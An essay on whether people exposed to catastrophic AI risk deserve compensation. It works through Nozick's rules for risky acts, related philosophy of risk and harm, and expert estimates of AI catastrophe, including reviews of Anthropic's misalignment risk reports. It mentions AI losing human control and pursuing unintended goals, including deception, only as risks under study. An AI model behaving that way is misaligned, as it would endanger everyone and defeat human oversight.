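# Compensation for exposure to catastrophic AI risk

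## The question, and why a catastrophe nobody survives changes it

Compensation for exposure to catastrophic AI risk is a problem in ethics and law about people who are alive while companies and governments develop advanced artificial intelligence. These people may face a higher chance of disaster than people before or after them, and most never agreed to it. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two main routes to disaster that worry experts: people turning very capable AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. Law and everyday morality have settled ways of dealing with someone who injures another person, but they offer much less to a person who spent years in danger and came out unhurt.

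In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5.

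Häggström describes three differences between the two situations, and thinks each gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. The stakes with AI are far larger on both sides, since it could give many millions of customers a useful product but puts eight billion lives at risk. And the driver asks the passenger, whereas Altman asked few people or none. The point about stakes is the weakest, because the benefits grow along with the danger, and people disagree about how much. The point about asking is harder to answer, although giving each of eight billion people a veto would block almost any large project.

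Häggström asks whether the driver may jump. A separate question is whether the passengers have a claim against the driver for the 1% risk if the driver jumps without asking them and the car lands safely on the other side.

*Exposure* means being subjected to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. The passengers in the car that lands safely bear a *pure risk*, one that never results in harm. *Advance compensation*, or ex ante compensation, goes to everyone exposed, before anyone knows who will be harmed. *After-the-fact compensation*, or ex post compensation, goes only to the people who are harmed, after the harm happens.

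With ordinary risks, the choice between compensating people for harm and compensating them for exposure can seem to affect only who gets paid and when. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people beside a factory, each resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an illness that does $1 million of damage, so about ten people will fall ill. The factory can wait and pay those ten $1 million each, or it can pay all 10,000 residents $1,000 each now. Either way, it expects to spend $10 million.

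### When nobody is left to pay or to collect

Human extinction breaks that equivalence. The factory could wait because the illness would strike only a few people, so there would still be victims or families to sue, a court to hear the case, and a company with money to pay. Even after the taxi crash, which kills the driver along with the passengers, the passengers' heirs can sue the driver's estate or insurer. Extinction would leave no heirs, estate or insurer.

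A polluter who must pay for any damage and has a chance *p* of causing damage *D* faces an expected bill of *p* × *D*. An AI developer that promised to compensate every victim of human extinction would face an expected bill of zero, however large *p* was, because nobody would be left to collect if extinction happened, and there would be no harm to pay for if it didn't.

Anyone who receives money for this risk must therefore receive it either before the outcome is known or after surviving without the risk ever having harmed them. In other exposure cases, a court can postpone deciding whether risk alone merits compensation by telling people to come back if they fall ill. Nobody can come back after extinction, so either exposure alone supports a claim or the risk of extinction never gives anyone one.

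It is less clear whether anyone could collect damages after a disaster that leaves survivors. An *existential catastrophe* is usually defined as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second kind might leave billions of people alive under a dictatorship, or under AI systems that no court could reach, with a right to damages they couldn't enforce. If a disaster killed a million people but left governments intact, the victims' families could sue, although the damages might exceed what the company could pay.

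There is also some doubt about what counts as a chance. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In a report dated 1946, three of them judged ignition very unlikely but added that the lack of experimental foundations "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, so whether people alive in 1945 were exposed to a chance of catastrophe depends on what "chance" means. They faced no danger as a matter of physics, but everyone on Earth faced a small one on the evidence available to the people in charge. Estimates of AI risk are chances in this second sense. It seems the right sense for judging a decision, since the people deciding have nothing else to go on. It is less obviously the right sense for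 deciding what someone has lost.

### The peak period

A modest yearly risk adds up. If the chance of catastrophe is *r* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings a yearly risk of 2% for ten years and that the risk then drops to 0.1% a year. People who live through the first decade face a total risk of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%, which is about eighteen times the 1.0% (1 − 0.999¹⁰) faced by people who live through a later decade. The *peak period* is the stretch of years in which the yearly chance of AI catastrophe is highest, which in this example is the first decade.

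Häggström applies the same reasoning to product releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against accepting that much risk again with each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th. Much smaller risks are not clearly harmless either. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, although Häggström hesitates to rely on that calculation alone when the probability is so small and the loss so large.

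People living through a peak in risk cannot know that it is one. Someone in the fifth year of the hypothetical decade sees an annual risk of 2% but cannot tell whether it will fall, stay level or climb, and some writers doubt that it will ever fall. Even afterwards, survival is only weak evidence of how high the risk was, because humanity would get through the decade 82% of the time at 2% a year and 99% of the time at 0.1% a year. To learn the true rate, later generations would need to understand how the AI systems of the time worked, much as later physics settled the question about the atmosphere.

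This matters more for some claims than for others. People exposed to the danger can press a claim against those who create it while the danger lasts, and that claim depends on how large the danger is. A claim against later, safer generations depends instead on a comparison that nobody can yet make.

### Current estimates of the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of expert opinion. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. Between September and November 2025, it asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030.

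That study uses "catastrophic" to mean, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy, rather than extinction. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, both figures fell to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

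These percentages cannot be added together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that chance, and they expect the risks to be correlated. They also warn that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. In forecasting tournaments, estimates for a much worse event, such as 800 million deaths, have ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Forecasters in one of these tournaments, which reported in 2023, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but AI has advanced a great deal since then.

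The panel also judged that the people most vulnerable to these harms, AI users and the general public, have little responsibility for preventing them. It placed most of that responsibility on governments and on the developers of general-purpose AI.

Most estimates of the chance of extinction itself come from individuals. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Scribner collects other guesses, which range from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%. Some of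 these people mean extinction, and some mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, says 10% to 20% and calls all such numbers wild guesses. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that the percentages have no data behind them and lend false authority to claims about extinction.

Assessments of current AI systems are less alarming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, as low, up from "very low" in its previous rating, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The evaluation group METR then reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess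 that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the company's report was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

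A second team had much more access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers also agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from people answering different questions. METR judged particular models at a particular date, the Anthropic researcher was talking about a decade, and the Delphi panel was rating lesser disasters. A person could consistently accept all three views, since the risk could be low today because current models aren't capable enough, and high later if models become so. METR's reassurance will therefore stop applying as capabilities grow.

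People still disagree about the risk in later years. Spread evenly, a 3% chance of extinction this century is about 0.04% a year, while a 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year, some 25 times as much. Compensation proportional to the risk would differ by the same factor. People also disagree about what follows from not knowing the probability. Shendruk takes the lack of data as a reason to stop relying on the numbers. Häggström, who puts the current risk well into double digits, holds that developers must show the danger is small before they release a model, and that they have not done so. The sceptics are right that nobody has measured this probability, but not knowing the odds would be a poor excuse for the taxi driver, and it is hard to see why it should be a better one for a company.

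### Loss, wrong and permission

Suppose again that the driver jumps the gap without asking and the car lands safely. Have the passengers lost anything? They are alive, unhurt and five minutes early. Perhaps being exposed to a 1% chance of death is a loss even if they survive, just as a lottery ticket is worth something before the draw even if it doesn't win. Or perhaps only a crash would have been a loss, and they were just lucky.

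Whether the driver *wronged* the passengers is a separate question. Most people would say yes, without first working out whether the passengers were worse off, because the driver risked their lives for a convenience. A stunt performer who agrees to make the same jump for a fee takes on the same 1% chance of death, but nobody has wronged the performer, even if that chance is itself a loss.

Suppose the driver announces a $500 payment to each passenger and jumps despite their protests. The payment might cover whatever they lost by being exposed to the risk, but it does not obviously give the driver the right to jump. A passenger could keep the money and still want the driver stopped from driving. Similarly, an AI developer might owe the public something for the danger even if building the technology is permissible. If building it is impermissible, paying every household may not change that.

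Yet payment must matter in some cases. Driving to work puts strangers at a small risk, and hardly anyone thinks drivers need each stranger's consent first. If money can make any risk permissible, a rich enough company may endanger anyone it can afford to pay. But if it never can, we need another explanation for why ordinary driving is allowed and jumping the bridge is not.

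## Nozick's three rules for risky acts

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Nozick (1974) tried to work out when paying people makes it permissible to endanger them, though he admitted that his answer was unfinished. As a libertarian, he believed that people have very strong rights over their bodies and property, and that the state should do little more than protect those rights. Such strong rights make it hard to justify even ordinary driving, which risks injuring people without their consent.

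On page 57, Nozick pictures each person's rights as a line around that person. A *boundary crossing* is an act that impinges on what the line protects, such as breaking someone's arm or taking their car. Consent makes a crossing permissible. Without consent, the question is whether the crossing is forbidden or is allowed if the person is compensated.

### How much to pay

Nozick defines *full compensation* on page 57 as an amount that leaves the victim no worse off than if the other person had not acted. Whether the victim is worse off depends on the victim's own preferences, although Nozick expects victims to take reasonable steps to limit their losses. He "shamelessly" ignores the difficulty of knowing what would have happened otherwise, including when the victim's position would have worsened the next day anyway.

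That case matters for AI because a developer could argue that a rival would have built the same system a few months later, so the public is hardly worse off. If every developer can point to the others, none of them owes anything, although together they created the whole danger. It would make more sense to compare the present with a world in which none of them built the system, but a definition based on one person's act at a time doesn't provide that comparison.

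Full compensation may also be too little. Suppose a company wants to store explosives beside a house. The owner would accept $3,000 or more, and the company would pay up to $10,000. Full compensation is $3,000. If the two had bargained beforehand, they would have agreed on a price between those figures, which is *market compensation*. If the company may act first and pay $3,000 afterwards, it keeps the entire $7,000 gain. Nozick calls this division unfair and arbitrary (pp. 63–65). He adds in a footnote that the same is true of harm done as a side effect, because a place to dump harmful effects also has a market price. He thinks the best way to discover market compensation is to hold the negotiation.

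AI developers have not negotiated with the public in this way, so anyone calculating what developers owe has to guess the price the two sides would have agreed on. Market compensation would include some share of the gains from AI, so a profitable developer could owe more than an unprofitable one for creating the same risk.

### The man who may break your arm

In Nozick's best-known example (p. 66), someone slips outside a house, breaks an arm and wins $2,000 in a lawsuit. A second person hears about it and thinks $2,000 fully compensates for a broken arm. A man then tells this second person that he may break their arm in the next month, and that he will pay $2,000 if he does and nothing if he decides not to. The second person doesn't feel lucky and spends the month jumping at noises.

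If the month passes without an attack, the listener gets nothing for the fear. A legal system that allowed assault at a price would leave many people in this position. Attackers might compensate their victims, even for their fear, but nobody would compensate the frightened people who were never attacked. Nozick concludes on page 67 that the public has a legitimate interest in banning such acts. He does not think this applies to every boundary crossing. He would not spend a month in dread if he were told that his car might disappear and that he would be fully compensated for it.

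On page 68, Nozick considers someone rich enough to compensate everyone he frightens. He replies that almost nobody could afford this and that people would also worry about announcements they hadn't heard, although he concedes that this remaining anxiety may be too weak to justify a ban.

Nozick is puzzled that people feel any fear when they know they will end up no worse off. His explanation, on page 70, is that they focus on one part of a package, the broken arm, and ignore the rest, the $2,000 in compensation. Fear of extinction is not puzzling in this way, because no compensation would follow. His argument from fear therefore applies better to extinction than to a broken arm.

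People who come safely through the peak period will be in the same position as the listener at the end of the month. But a complaint based only on fear leaves out many of the people at risk. A newborn baby and an adult who has never heard of AI are not afraid, though they face the same chance of death as someone who lies awake worrying about it. Nozick also wonders whether people who grew up among random attacks might get used to them, in which case fear would not be a very deep reason for banning anything. In a footnote, he asks whether the person creating a risk could hand out tranquilizers instead of money. By the same logic, an AI company could reduce the compensation it owes by falsely reassuring the public.

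Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, doubts that a libertarian can base a claim on fear. People may rationally fear falling down a well and getting no help. Libertarians hold that strangers have no enforceable duty to rescue them, so nobody owes them anything for that fear. Sobel argues that if an act is otherwise within someone's rights, other people's fear of it cannot make it a violation. This seems right, so the fear has to be of something people have a right against. AI catastrophe would meet that condition, since it would kill or injure people without their consent. But then the argument rests mostly on the danger, and the fear is only a further harm that the danger causes.

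### Forbid the act, pay the harmed or pay the exposed

How likely must a harm be before the risk of it violates someone's rights? On pages 74 and 75 Nozick considers multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and forbidding any act that scores above a fixed limit. He cannot find a principled place to put the limit, because his own tradition treats even the theft of a penny or a pin as a violation. Instead he sets out three possible rules for an act that might cross someone's boundary:

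1. Nobody may do it, and anyone who does is liable to punishment, even if they offer to pay and even if it harms no one.
2. People may do it if they pay those whose boundaries it actually crosses.
3. People may do it if they pay everyone who undergoes the risk, whether or not it harms them.

Nozick considers three rules for risky acts, which are to prohibit them, to compensate people who are harmed, or to compensate everyone exposed to the risk. He does not choose one rule for every act. He thinks paying people for exposure is plausible if creating a risk is itself a boundary crossing, perhaps because people know about the risk and fear it. The recipients could then pool their money to compensate whoever was harmed.

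Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis about the book, points out a missing rule, under which people receive one payment for the risk and another if it harms them. He thinks this is clearly the fairest rule, and notes that a worker in a dangerous job is likely to want both extra wages and compensation for injury. After extinction nobody could make the second payment, so people would only have been paid for exposure. The combined rule would matter a great deal after a disaster with survivors, because a developer that had paid everyone $100 for the risk would still owe damages to the families of the dead. People would not necessarily be paid twice for the same thing, since someone who could count on damages later would presumably ask for less in advance.

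Nozick compares payment for exposure with a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried. Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. For example, each person accepts the risk from other people's driving in return for being free to drive, and no money changes hands. Nozick thinks explicit payment for each risk would be fairer, because under Fried's *risk pool* a child who dies in a traffic accident never gets the benefits that adults get from imposing risks on others. But he finds explicit payment enormously cumbersome, because even if a central office kept records and settled balances every few months, somebody would have to work out every risk that each person imposes on everyone else.

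Fried's risk pool is a poor fit for AI. According to Sobel, the philosopher Peter Railton objected that people impose quite unequal risks on one another even in ordinary life. The imbalance is extreme with AI, because a farmer who has never used a computer poses no risk to an AI developer comparable to the risk the developer may pose to the farmer.

Paying people for exposure to AI risk is less cumbersome than paying them for exposure to traffic would be. A few companies create the risk of extinction, and it threatens everyone alive with death, so nobody would need to trace billions of small dangers that people impose on one another. An equal payment to each person might be close enough. Setting the amount would be the hard part, because estimates of the risk differ so widely. Paying eight billion people even $100 each would cost $800 billion.

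Smaller sums raise a different problem, which Nozick discusses on page 80 in a passage about pollution. If a polluter does 20 cents' worth of damage to each person in the United States, nobody will bother to sue. He suggests letting any law firm sue for the whole public, distribute the money to those who claim it, and keep the rest. At 20 cents for everyone on Earth, a firm could sue an AI developer for $1.6 billion. He also suggests that pollution should continue if those who benefit would pay enough to cover the costs to those who suffer. He insists that they should then actually pay, so an airline cannot just show that its passengers gain more than the people living under the flight path lose.

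### What the rules would mean for AI developers

Under prohibition, a government could punish a developer for creating the risk even if the system turned out to be harmless. Nozick gives one reason for prohibition, apart from fear, on pages 65 and 66. If no payment can make up for an injury, then allowing people to inflict it only if they compensate the victim amounts to forbidding it, because nobody can meet the condition. The death of everyone is a clear example of such an injury. This argument would rule out an act certain to cause extinction, but it does not settle what to do about an act with a 1% chance of causing it.

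The rule that developers must pay those they harm has opposite results depending on when the condition applies. If a developer owes nothing until the harm happens, it can impose any risk of extinction without paying. If it must show beforehand that it could pay, it can never impose any such risk. Neither result depends on whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Nozick discusses a milder version of this problem on page 78, when he asks whether people with no money or insurance may endanger others. Stopping them restricts many people who would never have hurt anyone, while leaving them alone makes others bear any harm they cause. Drivers can avoid this problem by buying insurance, but an AI developer cannot insure against extinction.

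Payment for exposure does rise with the size of the risk. Nozick remarks on page 77 that if the harm of death cannot be compensated, the next best course might be to pay everyone who bears the risk, "even apart from any issue of fear". This remark is the book's most direct support for a claim by people who survive the AI transition unhurt. Such payments would cover the baby and the adult who has never heard of AI. But the remark is tentative and concerns a second-best arrangement, and Nozick gives no argument that the people exposed have a right to the money.

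Payment for exposure also takes away people's power to refuse a risk. Rabinowitz observes that under prohibition, anyone who wants to endanger people has to buy their permission. Under payment for exposure, those people must accept the money and can avoid the risk only by moving away at their own expense. A factory's neighbours may be able to move, but nobody can move away from a risk of human extinction, so for AI this rule amounts to a compulsory sale.

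### Selling the right to a payment after death

On the same page, Nozick describes how people could benefit while alive from compensation for their own deaths. Suppose a factory gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and must pay $5 million to the estate of anyone it kills. Each neighbour's right to that payment has an expected value of $5,000. A neighbour could sell it now, perhaps for $4,500, to a company that buys many such rights. If the company bought all 10,000, it would spend $45 million and expect to collect about $50 million from about ten deaths. Every neighbour would have money to spend at once, even though the factory pays only for deaths.

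Nozick admits that the $4,500 would not fully compensate the neighbours who died, and that those who lived would profit from a harm they never suffered. He thinks each of them might still find the arrangement reasonably satisfactory beforehand.

The device fails for extinction, which would eliminate both the company that had bought the rights and the developer that owed the money. A sensible buyer would pay nothing for a claim that falls due only on extinction, however likely extinction was, because no one could collect on it. The low price would therefore not be evidence that the risk was small.

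It works badly even for a disaster that most people survive. A million deaths at $5 million each would create a debt of $5 trillion. If the developer had assets of $500 billion, each claim would sell for at most a tenth of its proper value. Buying many claims would not protect the buyer either. The factory kills a few neighbours at a time, so a company holding thousands of claims can predict its income fairly well. After a single AI disaster, a million claims would fall due on the same day, and the developer could not pay them in full.

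### Several laboratories, each a little dangerous

Nozick points out on pages 73 and 74 that acts too safe to frighten anyone individually can cause fear when there are many of them. Suppose that five laboratories each create an independent 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and that people become afraid once the total risk passes 1%. No laboratory would frighten anyone by itself, but the combined risk is about 2.5%. Closing one would still leave a frightening risk of about 2.0%. At most two could continue without causing fear.

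Each laboratory can therefore say truthfully that it does not cause the fear and that closing it would not end the fear. Nozick thinks there is a case for banning the acts in combination, but that banning every one of them would be needlessly strict. A central authority would have to decide which acts to allow, or tax all of them. His argument starts from a "state of nature", an imagined condition without government, where no such authority exists. On page 89 he adds that no private group may choose who continues. The people creating the danger could agree to a lottery for a limited number of permits, but each would have a reason to stay out.

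Rabinowitz draws the awkward consequence that people can lose their protection when a danger is divided among several owners. If one person owns several factories that together frighten the neighbours, the neighbours may order the owner to reduce the danger or shut down. If the owner then sells each factory to a different buyer, the danger is unchanged, but none of the new owners creates enough of it to justify a ban. An AI company could do the same by dividing its research among several independent firms.

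A government could solve this within its own country by licensing or taxing the laboratories, but the problem remains between countries. In another of Rabinowitz's examples, two communities face each other across a lake, and the wind carries pollution from many small factories on one shore to the other. Most people would expect the polluting community to control its factories, but Nozick's principles do not require it to, because he treats each factory's act separately. Rabinowitz would instead consider the acts together and limit their total risk through democratically made public rules, which would bind even those who never agreed to them.

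Charging for exposure avoids much of the trouble, since each laboratory would pay for its own 0.5% whatever the others did. This works as long as the risks are separate. If a laboratory takes fewer precautions because its rivals are close behind, the rivals are partly responsible for some of the danger from its systems, and there is no obvious way to divide the charge among them.

### Whether a halted developer has a claim

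Under Nozick's *Principle of Compensation* (pages 78 to 83), the payment goes in the opposite direction. People who forbid an act that only might harm them must compensate the person they stop for any disadvantage this causes. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Taking away the licence makes other people safer but leaves the driver paying for taxis in a society built around cars, and Nozick thinks the people made safer should compensate the driver for that.

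Nozick doesn't think people who prohibit a risky act must compensate everyone they stop. If someone tries to play Russian roulette with a gun pointed at your head, you may stop them without paying. A factory's neighbours likewise owe nothing if they stop the manufacturer from using an efficient but very dangerous process. Nozick first distinguishes these cases from driving by saying that almost everyone drives, whereas Russian roulette and dangerous manufacturing are not part of normal life. He then sees a flaw in this explanation, because Russian roulette is also a way of "having fun" and the dangerous process is a way of "earning a living", and everyone does both.

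He therefore turns to *disadvantage*, which he measures against a normal situation. The manufacturer loses money by switching to a safer process but still has other profitable options, so the ban makes the manufacturer worse off without disadvantaging it. But Nozick thinks compensation might be due to someone whose only way to make a living was the dangerous process, and perhaps also to someone whose only possible enjoyment in life was Russian roulette with a 100,000-chamber gun. He grants that both cases are extravagant.

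A halted AI developer seems much like the manufacturer. It might lose enormous sums, but it could sell other products, and its engineers and investors could earn a living elsewhere. Some users of AI might have a better claim. If AI tools had become as necessary as cars, and a government barred certain people from using them because they were unusually dangerous users, it would owe them compensation, as it would the driver with epilepsy. Patients who lose the chance of a cure because research has stopped would get nothing under the principle, since nobody has forbidden them to take a risk. This seems a serious gap, because they may have lost more than the developer.

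Handfield's *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* helps to explain when Nozick thinks people deserve payment for being stopped from acting. Nozick's Principle of Compensation covers bans on acts that merely risk violating rights, but not bans on acts that do violate them. Payment also depends on why the person wanted to act. Someone who threatens to play Russian roulette on you only to make you pay for their restraint gets nothing. Neither would a company that started a dangerous AI project in the hope that a government would pay it to stop. People with a genuine purpose receive enough to remove any disadvantage the ban causes them. Handfield argues that disadvantage must be judged by an objective standard, because Nozick gives no extra money to a person who loves hunting down wrongdoers and loses that thrill when a state takes over law enforcement. Similarly, a researcher who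 lived for AI work would have no claim for losing it if other decent work was available.

The distinction between violating rights and risking a violation affects the claims of both the AI developer and the people exposed to the risk. If creating a risk of death is itself a boundary crossing, the people exposed have a strong claim to payment, and a government that bans the project is stopping a violation and owes the developer nothing. If creating the risk only might lead to a crossing, the developer could at least ask for compensation under the principle, and the people exposed would have to rely on the tentative remark on page 77.

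Nozick says on page 83 that people may have a right to forbid a risky act only on condition that they pay compensation. This makes the principle coherent, though some readers will object that people must either have a right to forbid the act without paying or have no right to forbid it at all. But the principle also makes the outcome depend on wealth. Rabinowitz points out that people living near a rich owner's factory could shut it down without paying, whereas poor people who needed the same dangerous process to escape poverty could demand compensation before they stopped. If the neighbours couldn't afford it, they would have to live with the danger. Similarly, if a wealthy AI company and a struggling one created identical risks, only the struggling one would have a claim to compensation when a government halted it.

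### Whether strong rights against risk forbid too much

Sobel's main objection is that a theory meant to protect freedom would forbid nearly everything if it started from a powerful right against every unwanted effect on people's bodies, however slight or improbable. Under such a right, it would be wrong to fly a plane over someone's house, or to run a lawnmower if the fumes made a neighbour's skin itch once a year. It might even be wrong to light most fires.

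Nozick's solution is to let people cross others' boundaries if they pay compensation. Sobel calls this "cross and compensate" and thinks it is better than critics allow. Small risks require little compensation, so ordinary life can go on. If full compensation divides the gains unfairly, the person who crosses can pay more. Sobel also shows that it matters a great deal whether they pay everyone exposed to a risk or only those harmed. Suppose pollution gives each of a billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of death. Each might gladly accept a small sum for that risk, but probably no sum would satisfy the person it killed. Paying for exposure can therefore buy permission for activities that paying for harm would rule out, so an AI developer might prefer it.

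Sobel thinks the way out fails when someone refuses any compensation. He imagines a man like the billionaire Howard Hughes, who is terrified of contamination, has no use for more money, and would not accept any payment for breathing slightly dirtier air. Since full compensation depends on the victim's own preferences, this one man could shut down industry. Some of the eight billion people alive would surely refuse any payment for a risk of extinction, so a strict requirement to compensate everyone exposed to AI would amount to a ban. Rabinowitz argues similarly that the Principle of Compensation would let any single person forbid any act that carried a risk of death and caused uncompensated fear, as long as that person made up for the disadvantages of the prohibition.

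One of several possible replies is to pay everyone a standard amount, whatever they would have asked for. Sobel notes that this overrides people's own judgment about what is good for them, which a libertarian will dislike. Handfield tentatively suggests that standard payments are fair for rights whose benefits are easy to replace, such as ownership of a banknote, and less fair for rights like freedom of movement. The right not to be killed is closer to freedom of movement, if it fits on that scale at all, so the suggestion does little to justify a standard payment for AI risk.

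Another reply is to ignore risks below some threshold. Sobel objects that a tiny increase in risk would then turn a perfectly innocent act into a full violation. He adds that many innocent acts could together create a large danger, as with the five laboratories, and that a threshold suitable for endangering one person is unlikely to suit an act that endangers billions.

His own proposal is to let the strength of the right vary with the size of the risk and the seriousness of the harm. A large risk of death would need far more social benefit to justify it than a small risk of a small harm. As an illustration, he suggests that an act might have to do at least 20 times as much good as harm, although he concedes that no single number will fit every case. If this ratio is applied to expected deaths, an AI system with a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, or 80 million expected deaths, would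 have to do as much good as saving 1.6 billion lives. At a risk of 5%, it would have to do as much good as saving the life of everyone on Earth. These sums leave out future generations, who might lose or gain more than anyone alive.

Sobel's proposal explains why lighting a fire is permissible and why jumping the open bridge to save five minutes is not, and it requires neither the fire-lighter nor the driver to pay anyone. It therefore doesn't support compensation for people exposed to a justified risk. They would have to show that they lost something by bearing the risk, even though they were unhurt.

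## Whether exposure is a loss in itself: the irradiated patient

In a thought experiment published by the philosopher David McCarthy in 1996, Jones is visiting a hospital when scientists running an experiment there accidentally expose her to radiation. The dose slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer, and no one will be able to tell for some time whether she has it. She will die young if she does, but can otherwise expect a long and happy life. Handfield and Pisciotta use the case in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* to ask whether people should pay for the risks they create or only for the injuries they cause.

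If the hospital waits for a diagnosis before paying Jones, the money will do her little good, since hardly any sum makes up for imminent death. Compensating her for the risk is easier, because the risk was small enough that she might have agreed to it beforehand for a price. The hospital could pay that price now, while she probably has decades to enjoy the money.

That is a good reason to pay Jones early if the hospital owes her anything, but it doesn't show that the hospital does. She will probably never get the cancer, and if she doesn't, her life will be the same as it would have been without the radiation. People who come through the development of AI unhurt would be in a similar position. Was the exposure itself a loss to her?

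### What Jones might have lost

One answer is that Jones wanted to be safe and the hospital frustrated that preference. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing such a risk makes them worse off, whatever happens afterwards. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a similar view while describing it as widely unpopular. Under this account, a risk harms only people who don't want it, so a stunt performer who enjoys the danger loses nothing by facing it.

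Another answer is that exposure lowers Jones's expected welfare. Suppose the radiation gives her a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cancer that would take 40 years from her life. Her expected loss is 0.04 years, or about two weeks. On McCarthy's theory, she is worse off in prospect by that amount, just as a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $10. But Jones will in fact lose either 40 years or nothing. While the outcome is unknown, the average is a sensible guide to how much she should pay to undo the dose. If she dies of something else at 90, it is harder to identify a two-week loss.

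The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that exposing people to risk harms them by taking away safe options, which they need enough of to direct their own lives. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, explains this view with the example of someone who lays a trap on a path. A walker who happens to go another way is not injured but can no longer use that path safely. The view fits traps better than radiation, because Jones can still go everywhere she could go before, although any plan that depends on her reaching old age is now a little less secure.

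### The case that she lost nothing

Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun doesn't fire, and she never does it again. On a standard definition, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. The housemate is no worse off when she wakes up, so on this definition she hasn't been harmed. She might be frightened if she learned what had happened, but the fear would be a separate harm.

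Bowen doubts that exposure harms people merely by frustrating their preference for safety. He borrows the example of a man who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If it snows but he doesn't go, the snow has done him no good. Jones likewise wants to avoid the radiation because she wants to avoid cancer, and if she stays healthy she has what she really wanted. Bowen allows that a few people may value safety for its own sake. But it would be strange if the same round of Russian roulette harmed them and not their neighbours, and stranger still if that harm explained why the round was wrong.

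The argument from lost options is hard to apply to people who aren't making choices, such as a baby or the sleeping housemate. A baby isn't yet choosing how to live, so a risk takes no choices away from it, but playing Russian roulette with a baby is clearly as serious as playing it with an adult.

Rowe argues that risk cannot be a harm on either of the two usual interpretations of probability. If a probability is a degree of belief, it exists in the mind of the person creating the risk and cannot affect the victim. In one of his examples, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who doesn't notice. She believes that one of its six chambers holds a bullet. She behaves terribly, but Adam is in no danger because the chamber actually holds a blank.

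If probability is instead a fact about the world, a different example applies. A lottery machine with 20 balls will fire a gun at Adam if number 13 comes up. Someone who can predict the draw with certainty tells Adam's guardian that it won't. A guardian looking after Adam's interests would then pay nothing to remove the risk. Rowe concludes that the risk itself wasn't harming Adam.

The obvious reply is that real guardians have no such predictor and would be right to pay a great deal. Rowe answers that the harm would then depend on ignorance, which makes it a matter of belief again. The guardian may still be right to pay, but Rowe's answer suggests that the money would buy protection from a possible injury, since Adam has not yet suffered one.

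The legal philosopher Stephen Perry raises a related problem, which Handfield and Pisciotta discuss. The probability of an event depends on which group of similar events we compare it with. Jones's chance of cancer may be 1 in 1,000 among everyone who receives the same dose, but 1 in 50 among people with her genes. If the world is deterministic, a detailed enough comparison would put her chance at zero or one. Whether she has been harmed surely shouldn't depend on how much biologists currently know.

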